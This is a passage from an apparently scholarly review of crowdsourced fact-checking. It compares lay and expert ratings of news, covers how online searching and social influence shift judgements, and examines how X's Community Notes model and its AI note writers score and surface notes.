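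The experts' written reasons help explain this. Scientists mostly wrote about accuracy and evidence, while journalists gave more weight to the publication's reputation and professional standards. Laypeople can recognise a reputable newspaper more easily than a misused climate model, so they may have agreed with the journalists because both groups relied on reputation. Reputation is a useful guide when reputable publishers are accurate, but it is misleading when they get the science wrong.

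The crowds' correlation with the scientists was no higher with 25 people than with 15, so adding more people of the same kind would probably not have brought their ratings in line with the scientists'. Choosing between students and Upwork workers also made little difference, since the two crowds' average ratings correlated at 0.9 once each had about 15 people. Both crowds were much further from the scientists than from each other, so agreement between crowds can be poor evidence of their accuracy.

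Political leaning had a small effect on how far individuals' judgments were from the experts'. Republicans and independents were further from both groups of experts than Democrats were, as we might expect on a subject that divides the American parties. Education had no consistent effect. People with a college degree were further from the experts than those with a graduate degree, but people with only a high-school education or some college were not. Many in that last group were probably journalism students who had not yet graduated.

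The researchers paid each crowd member $150 and each expert $300 to rate all 50 articles, so fifteen lay ratings of an article cost $45, compared with $18 for three expert ratings. Crowd labels save money only when laypeople can work much faster than experts or accept much lower pay.

### Politicians' statements in and outside the United States

Michael Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas*, deals with single statements by politicians rather than whole news articles. He compared American crowd workers' judgements with published verdicts from PolitiFact in the United States and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. He concludes that non-experts often agree with experts, and that the quality of the non-experts' judgements depends on timing and on the workers' experience.

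Some of these experiments merged neighbouring levels of the truth scale before comparing the crowd's answers with the experts'. PolitiFact's scale has six levels, so a worker who calls a "mostly true" statement "half true" disagrees with the expert on the full scale but may agree once the levels are merged. Merging is reasonable if a developer needs only two classes, but it makes high agreement easier to achieve. Because the published verdicts served as the reference, these comparisons can't show whether the crowd did as well as a second fact-checker would have.

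*Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in Argentina. It used 20 statements by politicians that the fact-checking organisation Chequeado had already rated. Half of the statements were true, and half came from each side of politics. An experimenter read each one to 180 people, recruited through university mailing lists, who all clearly supported one of the two main political camps. Participants had ten seconds to look at each statement and could not see any evidence.

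Working alone, participants agreed with Chequeado on about 12 of the 20 statements. They also favoured their own political side, accepting about three more of its ten statements than of the other side's ten. This bias is a good reason to balance a crowd politically.

Some participants then discussed their disagreements with a supporter of the other side and answered again. The researchers formed crowds from these revised answers and took majority votes, which were correct on about 15 of the 20 statements. That is clearly better than one person, but well below the roughly 17 that Condorcet's theorem predicts for 29 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. The theorem predicts an even higher score for a larger crowd.

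The researchers looked at each statement separately to see why accuracy levelled off. Crowds drawn at random from the same participants were undecided about only one statement. On nearly all the others, they kept giving the same answer, even when it was wrong. Adding more voters like these would have made the crowd's answers more consistent without correcting its mistakes.

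## Experiments on how raters reach their judgements

Hiring more people could not correct the errors that the Argentine participants shared, but changing what raters do before they answer might.

### Three ways to judge the same article

Resnick and colleagues tested this on about 370 articles from the collections that Allen's and Godel's teams had used, including mainstream articles that Godel's published comparison left out. They randomly assigned American Mechanical Turk workers to one of three versions of the task:

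- **No research:** skim the article for about a minute, then rate it.
- **Own search:** skim it, spend up to five minutes using a search engine to look for evidence on both sides, paste in the best link, then rate it.
- **Shared links:** skim it, look at up to four links that own-search workers had submitted, choose the most convincing, then rate it.

The shared links were the ones most popular with liberals, moderates, conservatives and workers overall. Everyone rated how misleading the article was on a scale from 1 to 7. For each version, the researchers collected 54 ratings per article, 18 from each political group. Four journalists also rated the articles using the own-search version.

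### Measuring a crowd in journalists

The researchers set aside one journalist's ratings and measured how well other people's ratings predicted them. They did this for each of the four journalists and averaged the results. The correlation with the set-aside ratings was 0.65 for one other journalist's ratings, 0.70 for the mean of two journalists' ratings, and 0.73 for the mean of all three.

To find the rater equivalence, they then drew lay panels of every size from 1 to 54 and calculated the same correlation for each. Laypeople who did no research reached a correlation of 0.65 at 7.69 raters, which means using eight raters on 69% of the articles and seven on the rest.

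Every panel has to predict the same held-out journalist's ratings, whereas in Allen and colleagues' main analysis the crowd had an easier target than the experts. A single journalist's ratings are noisy, so even a perfect measure of what journalists collectively think would correlate with them at only about √0.65, or 0.81. But this noise lowers the correlations for lay panels and journalist panels alike.

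Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, show how far agreement with experts can differ from accuracy. Suppose experts label 90 out of 100 items correctly. A perfect classifier or crowd would agree with 90 of their labels. One that repeated all ten of the experts' mistakes and made ten others would also agree with 90, but would be right about only 80 items.

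### More agreement, but less gain from a larger crowd

| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one layperson with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between single lay ratings (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople needed to match two | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
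| Laypeople needed to match three | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Looking at evidence helped individual workers by about the same amount whether they found it themselves or not. Workers who saw shared links agreed with one another the most, but large panels of them predicted journalists' ratings less well than large panels of workers who had searched for themselves. A developer who judged labels by agreement between raters would therefore choose shared links, even though searching gave better predictions with large panels.

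The averaging formula explains why. Let r be one layperson's correlation with a journalist and ρ the correlation between two laypeople. The mean of n laypeople then has a correlation with the journalist of

r/√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n),

which approaches r/√ρ as the crowd grows. This gives a ceiling of about 0.71 without research, 0.77 with own search and 0.73 with shared links. Three journalists scored 0.73, so only the own-search crowd could clearly beat them. The increase in ρ from 0.46 to 0.51 looks small, but it was enough to make the difference.

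The shared-link workers agreed more with one another, but r stayed the same, so the extra agreement did not come from recognising what the journalists recognised. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the workers shared errors. When 54 people look at the same four pages, one misleading page can mislead many of them, whereas people who search for themselves may find different pages. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing independence directly, and its result matches the theory's prediction.

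Own-search workers may also have scored better because the journalists did their own searches too, and both groups may have found the same pages. If some of those pages were misleading, the workers' scores would improve without their judgements being more accurate. The researchers repeated the analysis on Allen's articles with that team's three fact-checkers as the reference, and own search again did best. About 16 own-search workers matched two fact-checkers, while 54 workers were not enough in either of the other versions. But those fact-checkers had also researched the articles, so this check doesn't rule out this explanation.

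The figure of 15 laypeople for three journalists is also imprecise. When the researchers resampled the articles, 95% of the estimates fell between 8 and 53. The advantage of own search over shared links is more certain, because panels of five did better with own search in 98% of the resamples.

Having workers do their own searches doesn't necessarily save money. The researchers paid $0.50 for a rating without research and $1 for one with it. Eight ratings without research cost $4, as do four from workers who searched for themselves, and either set roughly matches one journalist. Searching is worth the extra pay when a developer wants better labels than that, because adding more workers who do no research soon stops improving the labels.

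### Liberals, conservatives and journalists

Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the sum of three parts:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise.

The group offset is the gap between the truth about an article and the average rating a whole group would give it. It combines the constant tilt and the shared error, which are separate in the averaging formula. A constant tilt does not affect correlations, so the differences between the three versions must come from shared error and noise.

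Averaging removed most of the noise. The judgements of two random own-search workers had a correlation of 0.47, while the average judgements of two random groups of eighteen had a correlation of 0.94. When one group of eighteen was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation fell to 0.88, so each side had some errors or standards that the other did not share.

Looking at evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.82 without research, 0.88 when raters did their own search and 0.90 when they saw shared links. Part of this increase reflects lower noise within each group, but after correcting for noise, the correlation still rises from roughly 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.95. The researchers consider it plausible that both groups moved towards the truth. However, the groups agreed most when they saw the same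 links, and large crowds gained less from looking at evidence in that condition. Two groups can also converge because the same pages misled them both.

On the political articles in Allen's collection, workers' own searches raised the correlation between liberals and conservatives from 0.69 to 0.81, but one worker's correlation with a journalist barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43. With or without searching, it took about 15 workers to match two journalists. There were only 109 of these articles, so the researchers are unsure how much political news differs from other news. Still, a developer who wanted labels for political stories might pay for searches and get less partisan disagreement without getting any closer to journalists' verdicts.

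Liberals also predicted the journalists' ratings better than conservatives did. When raters did their own searches, about seven liberals matched three journalists, whereas eighteen conservatives could not match two. A developer could get a better score by hiring only liberals. But, as in Allen's study, liberals may have done better because they were more accurate or only because they shared the experts' political assumptions. If it was shared assumptions, hiring only liberals would add to a bias already in the reference labels.

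### Did searching attract better workers?

To take part, workers had to complete a sample task, pass a test on the instructions and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly. About 41% of workers assigned to the no-research condition qualified, as did 39% in the shared-links condition, but only 28% did in the own-search condition, where the task was longer and the instructions more complicated. The workers who qualified for own search may therefore have been more diligent or skilled to begin with than those in the other two conditions.

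Evidence seems to improve ratings even without much extra selection of workers. The shared-links workers qualified at nearly the same rate as the workers who did no research, yet individually they did as well as the searchers. If selection were the main reason for the searchers' better ratings, a developer could use a demanding entry test and skip the searches. We can be less sure how much of the difference in large panels between workers who searched for themselves and those given shared links comes from who stayed in the study.

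### What this explains about the earlier studies

Resnick and colleagues used one method on both collections to check whether Allen and Godel had reached different conclusions only because they used different articles. The pattern was similar in both collections. Laypeople agreed with journalists much less on the 98 articles from low-quality publishers, but journalists also agreed much less with one another, with a correlation of only 0.47. On these articles, about nineteen workers who did their own searches could match three journalists, while it took more than sixteen workers who did no research to match one journalist.

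How much the raters read seems to explain more. Allen's participants saw a headline and opening sentence, and fifty of them did slightly worse than one fact-checker. In the new study, eight people who skimmed the whole article did slightly better than one journalist, and about fifteen who also searched matched three journalists. Some of the improvement may instead have come from preparation. Resnick and colleagues had spent months improving their instructions, screened out workers who misunderstood them, and warned workers that they could be disqualified for very inaccurate predictions of other people's opinions.

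Godel's crowds also had full articles, so their poor results may have more to do with timing. Resnick's workers and journalists rated the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could find corrections that did not exist when the story was new. If searching helps mainly because it finds these corrections, it would be of little use to a platform trying to label breaking news.

### When searching makes false stories more believable

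In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, members of Godel's team (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged new, popular articles, with or without instructions to search online first. Professional fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe articles that the fact-checkers had called false or misleading.

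In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who first called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who first called it true changed to false. The effect was almost as large when new participants judged the same articles several months later, so waiting for corrections to appear didn't prevent it.

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Unreliable sites appeared in 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned at least one unreliable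 site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included many unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The unreliable results may not have caused the change, because people who choose poor search terms may also be easier to persuade. Still, the finding suggests how workers who search separately can make the same errors. If many workers paste the same headline into the same search engine, they will see many of the same pages, much as if a developer had given them all the same links.

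These results seem to contradict Resnick's, but searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | All true articles | True articles from low-quality publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +10.5 |
| 2. New articles, same people twice | +7.1 | +2.1 | +8.1 |
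| 3. The same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, same people twice | +6.7 | +3.0 | +8.5 |
| 5. Search results recorded, separate groups | +10.7 | +15 | +23 |

Much of the effect is therefore a general increase in belief, in true and false articles alike, which would leave the articles' ranking, and the correlations that Resnick measured, largely unchanged. In the first and fifth experiments, searching widened the gap in belief between true and false articles. In the other three it narrowed the gap, mostly because belief in true articles from mainstream publishers hardly rose. Many people already believed those articles, so belief had less room to rise. Among articles from low-quality publishers, where readers can't rely on a publisher's reputation, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones in every experiment.

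How much this harms a developer depends on how the labels are made. In the first four experiments, about a third of people believed the average false article without searching, and roughly two in five did after searching. A majority vote would still label that article false, but it could label as true a more convincing one that 45% of people had believed before searching. Mean ratings with an adjusted cut-off would be less affected, but they would still mislabel an article like the famine story if its unusual phrase led most searchers to pages that supported it.

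The instructions may also have contributed to the different results, since Resnick's workers had to look for evidence on both sides. That explanation is less likely because Aslett and colleagues found similar effects when they varied the wording of their own instructions. The reference labels were also uncertain. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if any one fact-checker changed their mind, the effects were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments re-tested.

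Searching doesn't always make false claims seem more credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Reliable information may have been easier to find for those videos. But ratings of misleading videos alone can't show whether people got better at telling true from false or just became more suspicious.

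### Seeing other people's answers

Raters can also influence one another directly, for example when they see earlier ratings or read the replies to a post. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students made five estimates for each question, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006 (198). Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

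Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates much more alike but didn't significantly improve the group's average. The students also became more confident. The group's error fell slightly, although other researchers have cited the experiment as evidence that influence makes crowds less accurate. Since the spread of estimates fell while the group's error barely changed, the identity that held for Galton's crowd implies that individuals became more accurate on average.

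Letting raters see one another's votes can make their agreement a less useful sign that a label is right. Suppose three people are each independently right 60% of the time. When they all agree, they are right 77% of the time. If they see one another's votes and everyone switches to the majority's answer, each person's accuracy rises to 64.8%, and the majority's answer stays the same. But because they now always agree, a developer can't use agreement to identify the more reliable labels. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels, or sends disputed items to an expert, therefore needs raters to answer before they see what others think.

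In 2017, Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported that social influence can also improve a group's average estimate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. In some groups of forty, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. After two revisions, the spread of answers in these groups fell by 43%, but the average individual's error also fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved by only 3%, and their group averages did not improve significantly.

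The mean improved because people with more accurate first answers changed them less. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 lb and two people guess 1,190 and 1,290 lb, so their mean is 1,240 lb. If the second person moves halfway towards the first, the mean falls to 1,215 lb, but if the first moves halfway towards the second instead, it rises to 1,265 lb.

In other groups, one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. The group's estimate then moved towards that person's, and improved if that person's guess lay in the direction of the truth. The four shared links in Resnick's study may have had a similar effect, since every worker who saw them was responding to the same few sources.

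The average does not always improve, even when everyone has equal influence. Becker found no improvement in a later experiment on financial forecasts. One reason, given in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, is that the effect depends on how people's first answers are spread. In Lorenz's experiment, most guesses were too low but a few were far too high. The average guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Seeing such averages led the many people who had guessed low to raise their guesses, which Lorenz and colleagues think may explain why the group's error fell slightly.

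Political groups also don't necessarily become less accurate when their members talk only to each other. In 2019, Becker and other colleagues studied people who exchanged answers within their own party. According to a summary of *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, pooling answers was still beneficial despite partisan bias. This is encouraging for developers who can't stop raters discussing their work, but estimating a number is different from judging a hoax. If most people believe the hoax, the few who recognise it will see that they are outnumbered. The group can improve only if those few keep their view and the others change theirs, and none of these experiments tested whether that happens with false news.

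### When workers use the same tool

Workers who never see one another's answers can still give correlated labels if they consult the same language model. The effect is the same as when some voters copy an opinion leader. Suppose a fifth of the workers submit the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time, and the rest are independently right 60% of the time. The average worker's accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, but the majority of a large crowd is now wrong whenever the model is, so the crowd's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 80%.

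If instead a tenth of the workers use one model and another tenth use a second, and the two models err independently, both are wrong about only 4% of stories. On the other stories, most workers are right, so a large crowd would be about 96% accurate. If both models always make the same mistakes, the crowd's accuracy is 80% again. To predict the damage, a developer would need to know how many workers use models and how often those models are wrong about the same stories. The accuracy of individual workers would not reveal the damage, because it goes up in every case.

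## Crowd judgements on live platforms

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the items and assigned people to rate them. On a live platform, people choose what to judge, can see what others have said, and may want to sway the result. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Twitter's crowd fact-checking programme, reports that contributors mostly judged tweets they came across during normal use of Twitter. People who followed an account were therefore more likely to judge its tweets. If followers also tend to trust the account, many of the people judging each tweet will make the same mistake.

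### Replies to unresolved rumours

Zubiaga and colleagues compared what people tweeted about the PHEME rumours before and after the facts emerged. Beforehand, supportive tweets tended to outnumber tweets that denied or questioned a rumour, whether it later proved true or false. The median support score was 0.156 for true rumours and 0.067 for false ones. (The paper defines this score as a share, which can't be negative, but also reports negative scores, so it is probably the surplus of support over denial.) The difference was statistically significant, so the tweets contained some information about which rumours were true, but a majority vote would usually have accepted both true and false rumours.

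Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that someone had already debunked. Before a false rumour was debunked, no thread in the sample began with a tweet denying it.

People who supported rumours also tended to have a higher ratio of followers to accounts followed than people who denied them. Of the 42 accounts with the highest ratios, 38 belonged to news organisations. These organisations usually cited a source, but some of the stories they passed on were false. A news organisation that passes on a false story resembles the opinion leader in the model of majority voting, whose mistakes can spread to most of the crowd.

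Other studies found very different amounts of correction. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, counted tweets about three false rumours that followed the bombing of the 2013 Boston Marathon:

| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
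| US special forces or private security agents were behind the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| A missing student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013) examined tweets posted after the 2010 earthquake in Chile. Around half of the tweets about seven false rumours denied them, while about 95% of the tweets about seven true stories affirmed them.

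Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers counted. The Chilean study seems to have counted each distinct text once, whereas the Boston study counted every copy. The 93,353 tweets that Starbird and colleagues collected about the girl contained only 3,275 distinct texts, or about 29 copies of each on average. If people copied the false story more often than the corrections, counting copies would raise the ratio. The rumours also differed. One Chilean rumour was that a well-known singer had died, which is easier to disprove than a government conspiracy.

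Neither study shows how well a crowd can judge a rumour before the facts are known, because both counted tweets posted after that point as well as before it. In the missing student's case, however, corrections had begun to outnumber the false tweets before the authorities named the real suspects.

### Why a count of tweets is not a vote

Condorcet's theorem applies only if each vote adds some evidence of its own. Someone who retweets a photograph of a girl in a race usually knows no more about her than the person who posted it. After two accounts claimed that police had named a missing student over the radio, false tweets about him rose from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 within about twenty minutes, as thousands of people repeated the same mistake.

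Such large numbers of people can provide very little evidence when their errors are correlated. By the earlier formula, 90,000 people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 are equivalent to about 20 independent raters. The correlation is probably much higher among people who share the same photograph.

People who doubt a rumour may also say nothing. Suppose 1,000 people see a false story, and 700 of them doubt it. If 10% of the believers tweet about it but only 1% of the doubters do, supportive tweets will outnumber denials 30 to 7, even though most people who saw the story judged it correctly.

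Replies can still be useful to a classifier, which can learn that a certain amount of denial is a warning sign even when most replies support the claim. Castillo and colleagues recommended using replies this way. But that amount would differ between Chile and Boston, so a classifier trained on one event could do badly on the other.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter launched Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Contributors write notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under an early rule, Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A group of like-minded people could easily meet that standard, so Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a model that predicts each rating:

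predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily contributors rate notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's term, which is higher for people who are generous to every note.
- iₙ is the note's own term, which is higher if people find the note more helpful than the rest of the formula predicts.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

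The program counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It isn't given anyone's politics, so it infers viewpoints from who has tended to agree with whom, by choosing the values that best predict all the ratings. It also penalises large values, to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty on the rater and note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can. X shows a note publicly if the note's own term is at least 0.40, and labels it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

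*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that the program now uses ratings from about 1.5 million people and recalculates everything each hour. It also calculates that the penalty on a note's own term has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that pull the term towards zero.

These figures are enough for a small example. Suppose the general mean is 0.4, no rater is unusually generous, and every rater has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). With those values held fixed, the note's own term can be calculated for four notes:

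| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Note's own term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 100% | 0.09 | No |
| B | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.09 | No |
| C | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.41 | Yes |
| D | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.41 | Yes |

All four notes would have passed the 84% rule. Each rating of note A is 0.6 above the mean, which the program can attribute to the note's quality or to a left-wing viewpoint. It attributes five sixths of the difference to viewpoint because the penalty on viewpoint is smaller. It can't explain note C's ratings this way, since a left-wing viewpoint would predict low ratings from the right, so it has to attribute them to the note's quality. Note D has some unhelpful ratings and passes only because it has 40 ratings. With the same shares but 20 ratings, its term would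 be 0.35.

Averaging the ratings of two rival parties can reduce their shared errors, as in the earlier example. This model is stricter than averaging because strong approval from one side can't make up for rejection by the other.

### Errors the model cannot detect

If both sides make the same mistake, the program treats this as broad agreement and raises the note's own term. A false note about a doctored photograph that fooled everyone would look exactly like note C. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied health notes and found that raters often mistook fluent writing for accuracy. People on the left and right probably both do this, so comparing their ratings would not reveal it.

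The model can also miss errors that divide people along lines other than left and right. *Two Fault Lines* explains that X gives each rater and each note a single number for viewpoint, to avoid overfitting. If that number mainly reflects left and right, a mistake common among investors in a particular cryptocurrency, for example, could look like agreement across the political divide if the investors came from both parties.

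The opposite problem is that the model withholds accurate notes that one side rejects. Note B would get the same score whether its two critics were right or wrong. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) describes a tweet calling Joe Biden "President In Name Only". A note stating that he was the president linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press, but 12 of 14 raters called these sources unreliable. A system that requires agreement across parties will struggle to correct a false belief that is popular in one of them.

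### Birdwatch compared with professional fact-checks

Saeed and colleagues collected the notes on 11,871 tweets from Birdwatch's first eight months, when contributors were all in the United States. With help from crowd workers, they matched 2,208 of these tweets to claims that professionals had checked. The professionals had given 1,793 of the matched claims a clear verdict. The table compares these verdicts with the majority view in the notes.

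| Professional verdict on the matched claim | Notes say misleading | Notes say not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |

The note writers and the professional fact-checkers agreed on 1,492 tweets, or 83%, which Saeed and colleagues call high agreement. Labelling every tweet misleading would have matched the professionals on 89%. Almost all the agreement was on false claims. When the professionals had found a claim credible, the note writers usually still called the tweet misleading.

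This is weaker evidence against the contributors than it seems. People mostly write notes on tweets they object to, so a tweet that repeats a true claim is unlikely to get a note unless something else seems wrong with it. Many of the mismatches came from tweets that contained several claims, where the note and the fact-check dealt with different ones. In another case, professionals confirmed that Biden had said he entered the Senate "120 years ago", while a note explained that he was joking. The comparison therefore shows that contributors usually recognise false claims, but gives little evidence of whether they can recognise true ones. It also barely tests crowds, because most tweets had only one or two notes.

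Contributors responded to a tweet before professional fact-checkers in 129 cases, on average ten times as quickly, while the fact-checkers were first in 26. But most of the matched tweets repeated claims that fact-checkers had already assessed before the tweet appeared. Contributors could look up those verdicts, so their agreement with the fact-checkers is weak evidence that they could have reached the same verdicts alone.

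### Accuracy, speed and coverage since then

Notes that survive the rating process seem to be mostly accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, cite research by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That figure covers only the notes people wrote, so it doesn't measure how many false posts had no note.

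Most Community Notes on X never get a final rating of helpful or unhelpful. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) counts 1.5 million notes written by January 2025, of which contributors had rated 135,000 helpful and 51,000 unhelpful. The other 1.3 million, including many that may have been accurate, stayed hidden from ordinary users. X effectively requires ten ratings before it shows a note, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes without a final rating have fewer than ten.

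Verdicts are also slow: among 30,800 health notes, Wu and colleagues found a median delay of 17.6 hours before a note received a helpfulness status, longer than the median false rumour in PHEME took to resolve. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than a tenth after about 48. The crowd therefore loses much of its speed advantage while the system waits for both sides to agree.

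Contributors still rely on professional fact-checkers. Research that Miller and colleagues review found that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. If platforms stopped paying fact-checkers and fewer fact-checks appeared as a result, the notes might become less accurate.

Contributors tend to challenge posts from the other political side and to rate their own side's notes as more helpful, according to studies that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite. The scoring model corrects for biased ratings, but it cannot correct for which posts contributors choose to challenge. If one party had more active contributors, the other party's false posts would get more notes, even if every note X showed was accurate.

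### When raters are rewarded for agreeing

In September 2022, Twitter began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched each note's final status. New contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. This resembles the bonus that CREDBANK's workers may have received for matching the majority, but Twitter's rule is documented, and researchers can compare behaviour before and after it took effect.

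Alimohammadi and colleagues reran the scoring model on ratings from that period. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, ratings correlated less strongly with how closely the rater's viewpoint matched the note's (0.53, down from 0.79).

The researchers interpret this as minority raters conforming to the expected result. The lower correlation alone could equally mean that people had become fairer to the other side. But minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to notes on controversial topics, by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else. This fits conformity better, because they were most likely to lose points on those notes.

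Tweets on controversial topics also gained less from the system. The share that received a helpful note rose from 6.1% to 12.6%, and from 6.2% to 19.9% for other topics. Both shares rose partly because Twitter relaxed its definition of helpfulness around the same time. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, which may have changed who took part. The new rule is therefore a plausible cause of these shifts, but not the only one.

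Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and generosity, instead of by how often they agree with the result. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. In their test, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%. The method removes the reward for conforming, but a rater who is reliably fooled by fluent writing is also predictable and would gain influence.

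### Meta's notes and notes written by AI

Meta has replaced its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes. In September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 more countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). The company has suggested that its work with professional fact-checkers could end (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*).

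Early evidence suggests that crowd notes cover few false posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This comparison favours the fact-checkers because they chose the posts, and the crowd may have covered others that they missed. Even so, 3% is far too low for notes to replace that website's work.

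Software now writes many of the notes on X, though people still do all the rating. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI note writers. It also runs its own, the Community Writer, which uses versions of the language model Grok. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X owns all six AI writers that dominate the system.

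AI writers have increased coverage. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers were introduced, and that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note from a person. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

However, one system now makes the first judgement on a large share of posts, which carries the same risk of repeated errors as taking training labels from a single language model. If the Community Writer misreads a certain kind of source, it may do so in every note that uses one, and raters would have to catch the error each time. X also trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. Because raters can mistake fluency for accuracy, this training could make false notes more convincing as well as good notes clearer. Miller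 and colleagues measured how often raters approved the notes, not how often the notes were accurate, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### What a classifier would learn from notes

A developer could train a classifier on millions of crowd judgements by treating every post with a helpful note as misleading, but the most obvious problem is the shortage of examples of accurate posts. This shortage was even worse in the Birdwatch pilot than in Community Notes as a whole. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) reports that only 5.72% of the pilot's notes endorsed a tweet as not misleading. Posts without a note can't fill the gap, because nobody assessed most of them.

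The missing labels would also bias the classifier. A false post is less likely to get a helpful note if few people see it or if the two parties disagree about it. A classifier trained to treat every post without a helpful note as accurate would learn to label obscure or politically divisive falsehoods as accurate. Adding more notes would not help, since the new notes would have the same gaps.

X has trained a classifier of this kind for a different purpose. The Community Writer uses it to predict which posts will receive a helpful note, based on their text, the attention they have received, and the author's followers and history of notes. On the largest stream of candidate posts, the classifier kept 17% of posts, including about three quarters of those on which a person had written a successful note. It is designed to reject posts that too few people will see for a note to collect ten ratings.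 This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but the same classifier would miss false posts with small audiences if it were used to detect misinformation.

Other classifiers are trained to evaluate the notes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 1,200 health notes to predict helpfulness. X uses a similar model to reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. If raters score notes higher for good style, such models will learn to do the same.

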